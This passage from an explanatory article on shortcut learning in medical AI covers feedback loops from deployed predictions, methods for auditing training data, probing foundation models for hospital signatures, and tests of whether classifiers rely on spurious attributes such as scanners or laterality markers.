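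**Ease of recognising the group.** Networks amplified the pattern most strongly early in training, when they had learned to recognise inversion but not yet the objects. Amplification then declined, with a slight rise near the end. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that networks predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, the networks dampened the pattern early in training instead. In another experiment, the researchers overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. Networks dampened the pattern when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when the group photograph was much more visible than the class photograph.

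By this reasoning, a model is likely to amplify an attribute that is easier to see than the disease, but not one that is harder to see. But the experiments used only artificial groups in ordinary pictures, so they don't show how large the effect would be in X-rays or patient records.

A measurement of amplification from a single training run can also be unreliable. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each and found that amplification varied too much between runs to rank the types. They also checked 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

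Some theoretical work supports choosing the penalty and training time carefully. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They defined amplification as a larger difference in error between two groups when the groups share one model than when each has its own. Amplification could occur even when the groups were the same size and there were no spurious correlations, and there could be a best penalty or stopping time for avoiding it. Because their definition compares errors, their results can't be converted into the gaps that Hall and colleagues measured.

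### Feedback through diagnosis

Once doctors use a model, its predictions can affect the records used to train its successor. Suppose the invented hospital tests everyone the hair-only model flags, and so diagnoses all 260 dark-haired patients who have hypertension. The model flags none of the 140 fair-haired patients who have it, and half of them go undiagnosed, so the records count these 70 people as healthy.

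| | True rate of hypertension | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired patients | 52% | 52% |
| Fair-haired patients | 28% | 14% |
| Gap | 24 points | 38 points |

A new model trained on these records would learn the 38-point gap, even if its probabilities fitted the data perfectly. The old model would also appear to have improved. Its accuracy against the recorded diagnoses would rise from 62% to 69%, and its AUROC from 0.625 to 0.71, because 70 of its mistakes would now match the records. The directional measure would not reveal the problem either, since it relies on the recorded labels being correct.

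The gap would not necessarily keep growing. The new model would give fair-haired patients a probability of 0.14 and, like the old one, flag none of them. If doctors still diagnosed half of the fair-haired patients with hypertension, the recorded rate would stay at 14%. It would fall further only if the lower prediction led doctors to check even fewer of these patients.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the same loop for laboratory tests. Developers often label untested patients as healthy, and many sepsis models do so by definition. If doctors test one group less often than another at equal risk, the model can learn to underestimate the less-tested group's risk, which encourages doctors to keep undertesting them.

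The team simulated one round of training under these conditions. The difference in AUROC between the groups grew when doctors tested too few patients in the higher-risk group. But when they tested too few in the lower-risk group, the difference never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly every case in that group. In the invented hospital, the overlooked fair-haired patients are the lower-risk group, so comparing AUROCs between groups might not reveal their missed diagnoses.

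There is evidence for the first step of this loop. In records of more than 400,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The difference doesn't prove that doctors tested too few Black patients, because the two groups may have had different medical needs. The study also didn't follow a model through deployment and retraining.

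*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated many rounds of training on ordinary pictures. Each round added new pictures to the training set, some of them labelled by the current model. The share of pictures that the model called dogs grew faster when it labelled 80% of the new pictures than when it labelled 50%. Overall accuracy still rose over 90 rounds, by 1.6% in the 80% case and 2.4% in the 50% case, because the training set became ten times as large. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could miss a similar drift.

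### Feedback through treatment

Treatment can reinforce a prediction or make it look wrong. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example of reinforcement. A hospital offers ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Better ECMO might by then have saved some of them, but the records would contain no evidence of it.

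The opposite happens when doctors give effective treatment to the patients with the highest predicted risk. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the patient's record shows a high predicted risk but no dangerous drop in blood pressure. In the pneumonia data, intensive care had made asthma look protective in this way before anyone used the model.

The same prediction can have both effects. If the invented hospital treated only the dark-haired patients it flagged, the gap in recorded hypertension would widen. But treatment would also prevent some of their strokes, so a second model trained to predict strokes might learn a smaller or reversed gap between the hair colours.

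van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, doctors have limited radiotherapy to patients with a good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook but respond best to radiotherapy. Withholding it shortens their lives and makes the model even better at separating them from the rest. In numerical experiments, harmful policies of this kind sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors had previously treated either everybody or nobody.

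The researchers also proved that if doctors give high-risk patients a treatment that helps everyone, the model's AUROC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. If a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

The largest simulation based on clinical records also suggests that patterns fade rather than grow. Akhil Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on predictions of death and acute kidney injury. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that care that prevents a bad outcome also changes how patients' signs relate to their outcomes in the records. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown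 to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. When the hospital had already used a model for kidney injury, a new model for death lost 8% to 15%.

Retraining is the usual response to a decline in performance, but it can make this problem worse. Liley, Emerson and colleagues showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that repeatedly refitting a score on patients whose care it has influenced can reduce its performance, even if the fitting method improves.

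There is much less evidence from models in actual use. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops that reinforce existing biases as "not yet observed in healthcare". More recently, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raised the possibility of such a loop for a Scottish score, because family doctors could already see an earlier version and act on it. The study did not measure whether a loop existed. Measuring one is difficult because a hospital rarely knows what would have happened without the model. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomised comparisons where possible. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers hiding the predictions for some randomly chosen patients, but warns that this could put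 them at risk once doctors depend on the model.

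## Auditing the training data for possible shortcuts

Developers can look for possible shortcuts in the training records before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method for doing this with images, text and tables. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, scores each attribute for utility and detectability. Utility is how much one can learn about the label from the attribute, and detectability is how well a program can recover the attribute from the model's input.

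An attribute generally has to predict the label and be detectable in the input to become a shortcut. Using an attribute that doesn't predict the label does little to improve the model's performance in training, and the model can't use one that the input doesn't reveal. At the invented hospital, for example, a model that uses photographs of patients' faces could learn hair colour as a shortcut, but a model that uses heart tracings could not, because the tracings contain no trace of it.

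| | Home hospital (hair colour predicts hypertension) | Second hospital (it doesn't) |
|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Useful and detectable: a possible shortcut | Detectable but not useful |
| Heart tracings | Useful but not detectable | Neither |

People are poor judges of whether a model can detect an attribute. Banerjee and colleagues' networks, for example, could identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. G-AUDIT therefore measures detectability by training a program to predict the attribute.

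### The two measures

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

For hair colour at the invented hospital, this is 0.044 bits. Drenkow and colleagues then adjust for how varied the attribute and label are and for the amount expected by chance. The adjustment for chance matters most for attributes with many categories. Among 200 patients, an irrelevant attribute with 20 categories would appear to provide about 0.07 bits, more than hair colour really does.

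To measure detectability, the team trains programs to predict the attribute *A* from the input, using k-fold cross-validation. Each record's predicted value *Â* comes from a program that was not trained on that record. Detectability is MI(*A*; *Â*), with the same adjustments.

A program can sometimes predict an attribute that has left no trace in the input. Suppose a program could recognise hypertension perfectly from heart tracings, and that 65% of patients with hypertension at the home hospital have dark hair, compared with 40% of the others. If the program guessed "dark" for everyone with hypertension and "fair" for everyone else, it would be right about hair colour 62% of the time.

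Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this problem with an "invisible artifact". They left a set of skin images unchanged but gave each one a made-up yes-or-no attribute that was correlated with cancer. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted this non-existent attribute well above chance. The team's solution was to measure the information that the predictions provide among patients with the same label:

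CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = H(*Â* | *Y*) − H(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

By this measure, the invisible artefact's detectability was indistinguishable from zero. The measure was still sensitive enough to detect random noise added to images, even when the noise was so weak that a network could recognise it with an AUROC of only 0.71.

G-AUDIT instead trains a separate program for each value of the label and then pools the predictions. This reduces the leak but may not remove it. If each program just guessed the more common hair colour in its own group, the pooled guesses would still be right 62% of the time. The leak can't be large when the attribute's utility is low, and utility was low in the team's skin images.

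Conditioning on the label is appropriate when the disease affects the input, as a tumour affects a photograph of the skin, but it can mislead when the input describes causes of the outcome. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of death, which either injury or disease can cause. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general. This is the same collider bias that linked hair colour to hypertension among admitted patients. The team therefore does not condition on the label in such cases.

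### Estimating a worst-case loss

Utility and detectability scores don't measure how much accuracy a model could lose. To estimate this, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial attribute to the data, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. At first, the attribute matches the label for every patient. They then flip it for a random share of patients, always less than half, which lowers its utility but leaves it fully detectable.

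They train a model at each level of utility and test it twice. In the first test, the artificial attribute has the same link to the label as in training. In the second, the link is reversed, so that every healthy patient has the attribute and no sick patient does. The drop in AUROC between the two tests is their estimate of the worst-case performance loss from a real attribute of the same utility.

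Complete reversal is more extreme than anything a hospital is likely to encounter. At the third hospital, where the link between hair colour and diet was reversed, the hair-only model still had an AUROC of 0.375. If every patient with hypertension had fair hair and everyone else had dark hair, its AUROC would be zero. Drenkow and colleagues call their estimate an approximate upper bound, but it covers only one attribute at a time, so a model that relied on several could conceivably lose more performance.

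Pavlak and colleagues have the better evidence that the two measures predict harm. They added artefacts to skin images, varying how strongly each correlated with cancer, to make 36 combinations. Their method detected the artefact in 32 of these. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the models. When they reversed the correlation, performance tended to fall more for artefacts with higher utility and, among those with equal utility, for the more detectable ones.

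### Skin images

In their first test, Drenkow and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images from several centres. The task was to separate malignant from benign lesions. They left out images with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
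| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The utilities look tiny, but even a 24-point gap in hypertension between hair colours would give a utility of only about 0.04. The estimated worst-case loss in AUROC for year, height and width was about 0.2.

The original height and width of an image were still detectable after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Size probably matters because it indicates the camera or clinic. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) reports that, according to the organisation that runs the collection, image dimensions in its competition data are a good proxy for the instrument.

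ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how a camera can become linked with cancer in training data. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while another was a general practice with far fewer cases, and the two used different cameras. One of the clinics also regularly photographed lesions next to a ruler to track their growth. A model trained on both clinics' images could use the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer and do badly on smartphone pictures.

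To test how rulers in photographs affect a model's predictions, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei skewed their training data by removing benign lesions photographed with rulers and duplicating malignant lesions photographed with them. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.999 on 130 lesions without rulers, but 0.831 when the researchers superimposed rulers on the same pictures. In a similar experiment, surgeons' ink marks reduced the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.902. The researchers chose the amount of skew to reproduce failures that others had reported, so these figures don't measure how much rulers would affect a model trained on ordinary data.

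The ranking of attributes depends on the dataset. Pavlak and colleagues audited an older collection of skin images from two sites and ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink. In ISIC 2019, skin colour was moderately detectable but had no measurable utility.

### Clinical notes and intensive care records

The second test used 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical records that experts had labelled for stigmatising language. Each passage contained a keyword with ten words on either side. A model had to distinguish, for example, a doctor who doubts what a patient "claims" from a mention of insurance claims. The three tasks covered language about patients' credibility, compliance with medical advice, and appearance or demeanour.

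For compliance and appearance, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can carry information about both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex. It wasn't clear whether the label affected the text or the text affected the label, so the researchers measured detectability with and without conditioning on the label, and the results differed little.

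The third test used 34,386 intensive care records to predict death from information about the first 24 hours. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the table contained a negative number in its place. Zeros in the pneumonia data similarly revealed which patients doctors had chosen to measure. Ventilator use and drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable. For some attributes, the estimated worst-case loss in AUROC was as much as 0.2, assuming the model could detect them perfectly.

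Drenkow and colleagues compared these detectability scores with how easily they could recover each attribute from inside a model trained to predict death. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across the six types of program they used to measure detectability. The scores for individual attributes varied with the type of program, so the team suggests using several types.

### Simpler checks

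Developers can look for possible shortcuts by tabulating label rates by hospital, device and period. If 30% of the images from one scanner show cancer and 5% of those from another do, a model could use the scanner as a shortcut. A sudden change in the rate from one year to the next might reflect a new clinic or a new definition of the disease.

Deciding beforehand which attributes should be unrelated also helps. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives the example that the type of slide scanner should not depend on patients' age, whereas diagnoses may. The choice of scan protocol can depend on the suspected diagnosis. Ong Ly and colleagues note that patients with suspected interstitial lung disease may get scans designed to confirm it, while others get a general protocol. Counting the diagnoses under each protocol would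 reveal this pattern.

A permutation test checks whether a difference could be due to chance. The developer shuffles the attribute at random among the patients, recalculates the difference in label rates, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. For the 14-point gap among the first 200 patients at the invented hospital, the p-value would be about 0.06. The standard-error formula gave 0.04 because it doesn't account for patients coming in whole numbers. A developer who used 0.05 as a strict cut-off would call the gap statistically significant using the formula but not using the permutation test.

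The developer can also shuffle hair colour only among patients with the same true diet. The 24-point gap still appears in the shuffled data, which shows that diet accounts for it.

Permutation tests are also useful for comparing models. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* applied a permutation test to two simulated models and found that chance would rarely produce the gap between the sexes in one model (p = 0.008) but could easily produce the gap in the other (p = 0.57).

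Developers who test many attributes need to correct for the number of comparisons, for example with the Bonferroni correction. But a strict correction makes real patterns easier to miss, and in an initial screen a false alarm usually leads only to some extra checking. With tens of thousands of records, the size of a difference matters more than its p-value.

Automated detectors need checking too. Several methods in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, flagged a shortcut every time in test data that contained none. Running a detector on data with a shuffled attribute would reveal this fault.

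### What an audit can miss

An audit can only cover attributes that somebody has recorded. Few hospitals record hair colour, so an audit of the invented hospital would probably miss it, though it might flag patients' home town. Drenkow and colleagues' test on ISIC 2019 did not include rulers. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) later found rulers in 3,445 images from the same collection, ink marks in 621 and dark borders from the lens in 9,187, more than a third of the total. Pavlak and colleagues had used extra data from Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei to audit rulers and ink in the older collection.

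Scanners automatically store some settings with each image, but *Meta-CLIP* (2026) notes that these records can be less complete for some scans than for others. Public datasets may also lack documentation. *State of abdominal CT datasets* reports that there is no established checklist for judging their quality as training data, and its reviewers had to mark some categories of bias as "not available". Leaving out incomplete records, as Drenkow and colleagues did with the skin images, could also hide a pattern if one clinic keeps poorer records than the others.

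A high score on both measures is a reason to investigate an attribute, but it doesn't prove that a model uses it. Utility is measured for the attribute alone, without accounting for the other information available to the model. Hair colour would get the same utility score even if the model already had the patient's true diet and hair colour added nothing. Finding out whether a particular model relies on hair colour requires testing that model.

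Low utility doesn't guarantee that an attribute is safe either. Two attributes can each be useless alone but predict the label together, and an audit that scores them separately would miss this. In Nagarajan and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs, the tint caused errors without being correlated with the animal, so the audit would miss that too.

Detectability depends on the program that measures it, because a stronger program might detect an attribute that a weaker one missed. The scores are also hard to compare between datasets. Drenkow and colleagues therefore suggest ranking the attributes within a dataset rather than setting a fixed threshold for either measure.

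The two measures also cannot identify which associations are medically legitimate. Drenkow and colleagues say that this takes expert knowledge, because a real cause of disease can score highly on both. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's location out of their ranking because they are clinically relevant to skin cancer. The intensive care data contain harder cases, such as ventilator use. Patients on a ventilator are usually very ill, so ventilator use is a reasonable predictor of death, but the association might be different at a hospital that starts ventilation earlier or later.

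## Testing whether a trained model relies on a shortcut

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, although a knee shows no sign of either habit. They used ResNet18, a fairly small image network, and a public collection of knee X-rays (over 25,000, according to ZME Science). The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

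Networks predicted other attributes from the same X-rays much more accurately. ZME Science reports that they identified patients' sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. They could also learn to identify the make of the X-ray machine and the year of the image. These attributes probably explain the result for beer. Men drink more beer than women on average, and drinking habits differ between regions, so a network that can recognise sex and clinic will do better than chance without any direct information about beer.

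The researchers tried to remove some of these cues, including differences between clinics and machine makers. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as only marginally successful. Hill said that when the team stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. Removing a known cue therefore doesn't guarantee that the retrained model is free of shortcuts.

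Hill and colleagues trained their networks specifically to predict patients' beer drinking, sex or clinic. As Health Imaging reports, they cautioned that a network's ability to learn an attribute doesn't mean it will use that attribute when trained for another task. A network trained on the same X-rays to detect arthritis might or might not use the clinic as a shortcut.

### Containing information and relying on it

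A model contains information about an attribute if somebody can recover the attribute from its inputs or internal calculations. It relies on the attribute if its predictions would change when the attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. The difference is easy to see at the invented hospital, where we know exactly what each model does:

| Features the model receives | Patients whose hair colour a second program can guess from those features | Change in predicted risk if only hair colour changes | AUROC at the home, second and third hospitals |
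|---|---|---|---|
| True diet | 80% | None | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| True diet and hair colour | 100% | None | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Diet answer and hair colour | 100% | 17.6 points | 0.67, 0.59, 0.50 |
| Hair colour | 100% | 24 points | 0.63, 0.50, 0.38 |

The first model never receives hair colour, but a program given patients' diets can predict hair colour correctly for 80% of them, because the two match that often at the home hospital. The second model receives hair colour but gives it a weight of zero. Neither model relies on hair colour. Hair colour can be recovered from both the second model and the third, so this test doesn't distinguish them, even though the third loses all its predictive value at the third hospital.

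Researchers can't directly read how much weight a real network gives to hair colour, so they have to infer its reliance by changing something, such as the training data, the training procedure or the image.

### Probing the internal features

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a trained model's internal features, the numbers that its layers produce. Banerjee and colleagues used a probe when they fitted a final layer to a frozen disease network to predict race.

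Brown and colleagues probed for age in networks that detected fluid around the lungs (effusion) on chest X-rays. The probe's age estimates were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion networks therefore contained some information about age, but much less than the X-rays did.

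A successful probe proves that the information is available to later layers of the model. The model can't rely on the information without this, but it may still not use it. A failed probe is evidence against reliance only if the probe was strong enough. In Askari and Golnari's work, for example, a small neural network could still predict patients' sex after a procedure had hidden it from linear probes.

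Later experiments confirmed that probe scores are a poor measure of reliance. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained networks to detect effusion on chest X-rays. Nearly all the training patients with effusion were women and nearly all the others were men, with only 50 of 10,000 images breaking the pattern. One network was right for only 26% of patients in the group where it did worst. A probe recovered sex from its features with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was almost the same, 0.91, for a network trained on balanced data, even though that network did much better in its worst group. The probe scores differed more for a second type of network, at 0.88 and 0.76, so they can sometimes be informative.

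### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on big datasets and reuse for many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model's features can spread to every system built on that model. Studies from 2026 provide strong evidence that many foundation models encode which hospital or scanner their data came from, but there is less evidence on how often their diagnoses depend on this information.

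Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested how well the site of each scan could be decoded from three versions of a brain-scan network. One version was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. In the scores below, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scores are for the last layer and cover 546 people at six sites, while the score for the scan itself covers 331 of these people.

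| What the probe received | Score for site |
|---|---|
| Features from the brain-pretrained network | 0.95 |
| Features from the CT-pretrained network | 0.93 |
| Features from the untrained network | 0.96 |
| The scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values | 0.95 |

Pretraining had therefore not created the site signal, which was clear even in a tiny, blurred version of the scan. No score for age, sex or autism diagnosis exceeded 0.41 at any depth of the networks. Differences between sites in patients' recorded age, sex and diagnosis explained very little of the signal, though unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, might explain more. If knee X-rays contain equally crude traces of the clinic, that would help explain why Hill and colleagues could not remove them.

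Rahbar recommends repeating every probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the raw input. Without these two controls, a high score is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Repeating the split between training and test patients also matters. On a single split, pretraining seemed to help with age, sex or diagnosis in five of 30 comparisons, but across 50 splits it seemed to help in only one.

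*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) also found that traces of the data source could dominate clinically relevant signals in two models of brain activity. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) cites a test of ten foundation models for pathology slides, all of which strongly represented the medical centre each slide came from. The models' errors were also related to the centre, which is better evidence of reliance than a probe score. A later study extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres.

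A model can fail elsewhere for reasons other than a hospital signature. Luu and Tuchinov took features from eight sources, including four foundation models, for 4,167 brain scans in 17 public datasets. They trained a linear classifier on 16 datasets to recognise the type of MRI sequence and tested it on the remaining one. The sequence is a scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Every set of features distinguished the sequences within a dataset, but most failed to do so on a new dataset.

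The researchers then applied four standard methods for removing the dataset's signature. None improved the results on new datasets, because the same difference between sequences appeared in different features in different datasets, and removing the signature does not align those features. For example, a high value of the tenth feature might indicate one type of scan at one hospital, while the fortieth feature might show the difference at another.

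3DINO and SAM-Med3D, two models pretrained on many organs, were consistent enough to work on new datasets, while two models pretrained specifically on brains did no better than an untrained network. Sequence type is not a diagnosis, but the same explanation also accounted for failures to recognise patients' sex.

### Varying the correlation

A more direct test is to change how strongly the attribute is correlated with the disease and see whether the model's performance changes. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, using photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They compared four scanners of the same make and model, each with its own quirks, such as broken sensors, ring-shaped noise or a slightly different laser.

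For the disease experiments, the team used calf images from two of the scanners, covering 295 people, about half of whom had narrowed leg arteries (peripheral artery disease). They first tried to remove the scanners' traces in five steps, which included filling in for broken sensors and reducing the ring-shaped noise. The images looked much more alike afterwards, but a network still identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. When the network was given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was still 0.98.

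The researchers then selected training patients so that scanner and disease were correlated to varying degrees. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of sick and healthy patients on one scanner, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the other. A value of 0 means no correlation, and 1 or −1 means that the diagnosis can be known from the scanner alone. The correlation between hair colour and hypertension at the invented hospital is about 0.24.

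A network trained with a correlation of −0.5 between scanner and disease did well on test patients with the same correlation or a stronger one. Its AUROC dropped as the correlation weakened, and dropped further when it reversed. The network predicted disease too often for one scanner and too rarely for the other. These differences appeared even in networks trained at a correlation of 0.25 in either direction, and they grew as the correlation strengthened. At the most extreme correlations, the networks' predictions depended only on the scanner.

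A network trained on data with no correlation between scanner and disease performed about equally well on all the test sets. This comparison was needed because choosing test patients by scanner and disease could have made the task harder for any model. The network's early layers still contained more information about the scanner than about the disease, but it made little or no use of the scanner information.

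The main weakness of the disease experiments is that the two scanners were different versions of the same model. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect could come from the version and not the individual machine. The disease was also much harder to recognise than the scanner, with an AUROC of about 0.77 for the disease, and they think this made the model more likely to use the shortcut. If the diagnosis were easier, a model might not rely on the scanner until the correlation was stronger.

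A model doesn't always rely completely on a shortcut, even one that correlates perfectly with the label. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one experiment, all the tumour slices came from scanners with one magnetic field strength and all the others from scanners with another. In further experiments, they matched tumours with patients' ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, or turned the tumour-free images upside down. They tested every network on patients without the planted pattern.

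| Attribute matched with tumours | Accuracy on validation patients with the pattern | Accuracy on test patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (three sizes of training set) | 71–79% | 77–82% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image turned upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

The images from the two field strengths look the same to the eye, but the networks relied almost entirely on the difference between them. The patient attributes did less harm, presumably because they were harder to detect in a slice of breast tissue.

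Planting a correlation in the training data shows whether a type of model will learn it, but not whether a finished model trained on ordinary records has done so. To test a finished model, a developer can change only the test patients, but the result needs to be compared with that of a model like Bender and colleagues' uncorrelated one. If the invented hospital chose test patients so that dark hair was equally common among those with and without hypertension, the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.64 even for the model that uses only true diet and ignores hair colour. This is because most dark-haired patients with hypertension eat salty food, so including fewer of them also weakens the link between diet and disease.

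### Varying how strongly the model encodes the attribute

Brown and colleagues designed shortcut testing (ShorT) for attributes that, like age, can be both a real risk factor and a shortcut. The method changes how much the network learns about the attribute instead of changing the patients.

The network has two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share internal features. Training normally adjusts these features to reduce the error in each output. ShorT multiplies the adjustments from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, while a negative one makes age harder to recover from the features. The team trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random starting points for each.

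For each network, the researchers measured how well a probe could recover patients' age and how much the error rates varied with it. They called the second measure separation, and calculated it by fitting one curve relating sensitivity to age and another relating the false positive rate to age, then averaging the steepness of the two. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a performance change of about 10.5% per decade of age, and zero means no steady trend with age.

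If the network uses age as a shortcut, networks that encode age more strongly should be less fair. The researchers tested this with a rank correlation between the probe's error and separation. A larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation points to a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
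|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | About zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | 19 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the planted correlation, which is good evidence that the method works. They also show again why probing alone can't establish whether a model relies on a shortcut. Among networks from which a probe could recover age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

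The network that classifies skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed more cases of acne in older patients, but the team found no significant relation between the age encoding and the difference in missed cases. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or the data containing too few examples. This is plausible, but the correlation of −0.18 is hardly weaker than the −0.22 they took as a sign of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the acne result doesn't rule out a small effect.

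The team also measured how strongly networks for detecting an enlarged heart encoded race. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47, positive here because a higher probe score meant stronger encoding). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

ShorT detects whether a training set-up produces a shortcut, but does not measure how much the shortcut matters. It needs data with recorded patient attributes and networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode those attributes. Training 125 networks also takes a lot of computation. Because ShorT tests for unfairness, it could miss a shortcut that harms every group equally.

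### Editing the input

A developer can test a finished model by changing one part of a patient's record or image and seeing how much the predictions change. This is simple with a table, where the developer can switch hair colour from "dark" to "fair" in every row, but takes more work with images. Switching the hair colour column won't reveal whether the model relies on other columns that stand in for it.

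The best-known example is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They copied how other teams had built covid-19 detectors early in the pandemic. The 408 X-rays from patients with covid-19 came from journal figures and websites, while more than 112,000 from patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

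The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. Networks trained on the Valencia images, which came from one region and one research team, also did badly on the other dataset. The researchers tested whether the networks' complexity or the way the X-rays were labelled could explain the drop. Simpler models lost as much performance, and so did the original networks when the team counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19.

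The researchers looked at laterality markers, the letters that show which side of an X-ray is left or right, because their style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between an X-ray with covid-19 and one without it, then compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. They needed this control because any pasted patch might change a network's output.

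In the X-ray without covid-19, the new marker multiplied the network's predicted odds of the disease by about a million. Only four of the random swaps had a larger effect. In the X-ray with covid-19, the marker swap divided the odds by about 280, and no random swap lowered them as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the covid-19 X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

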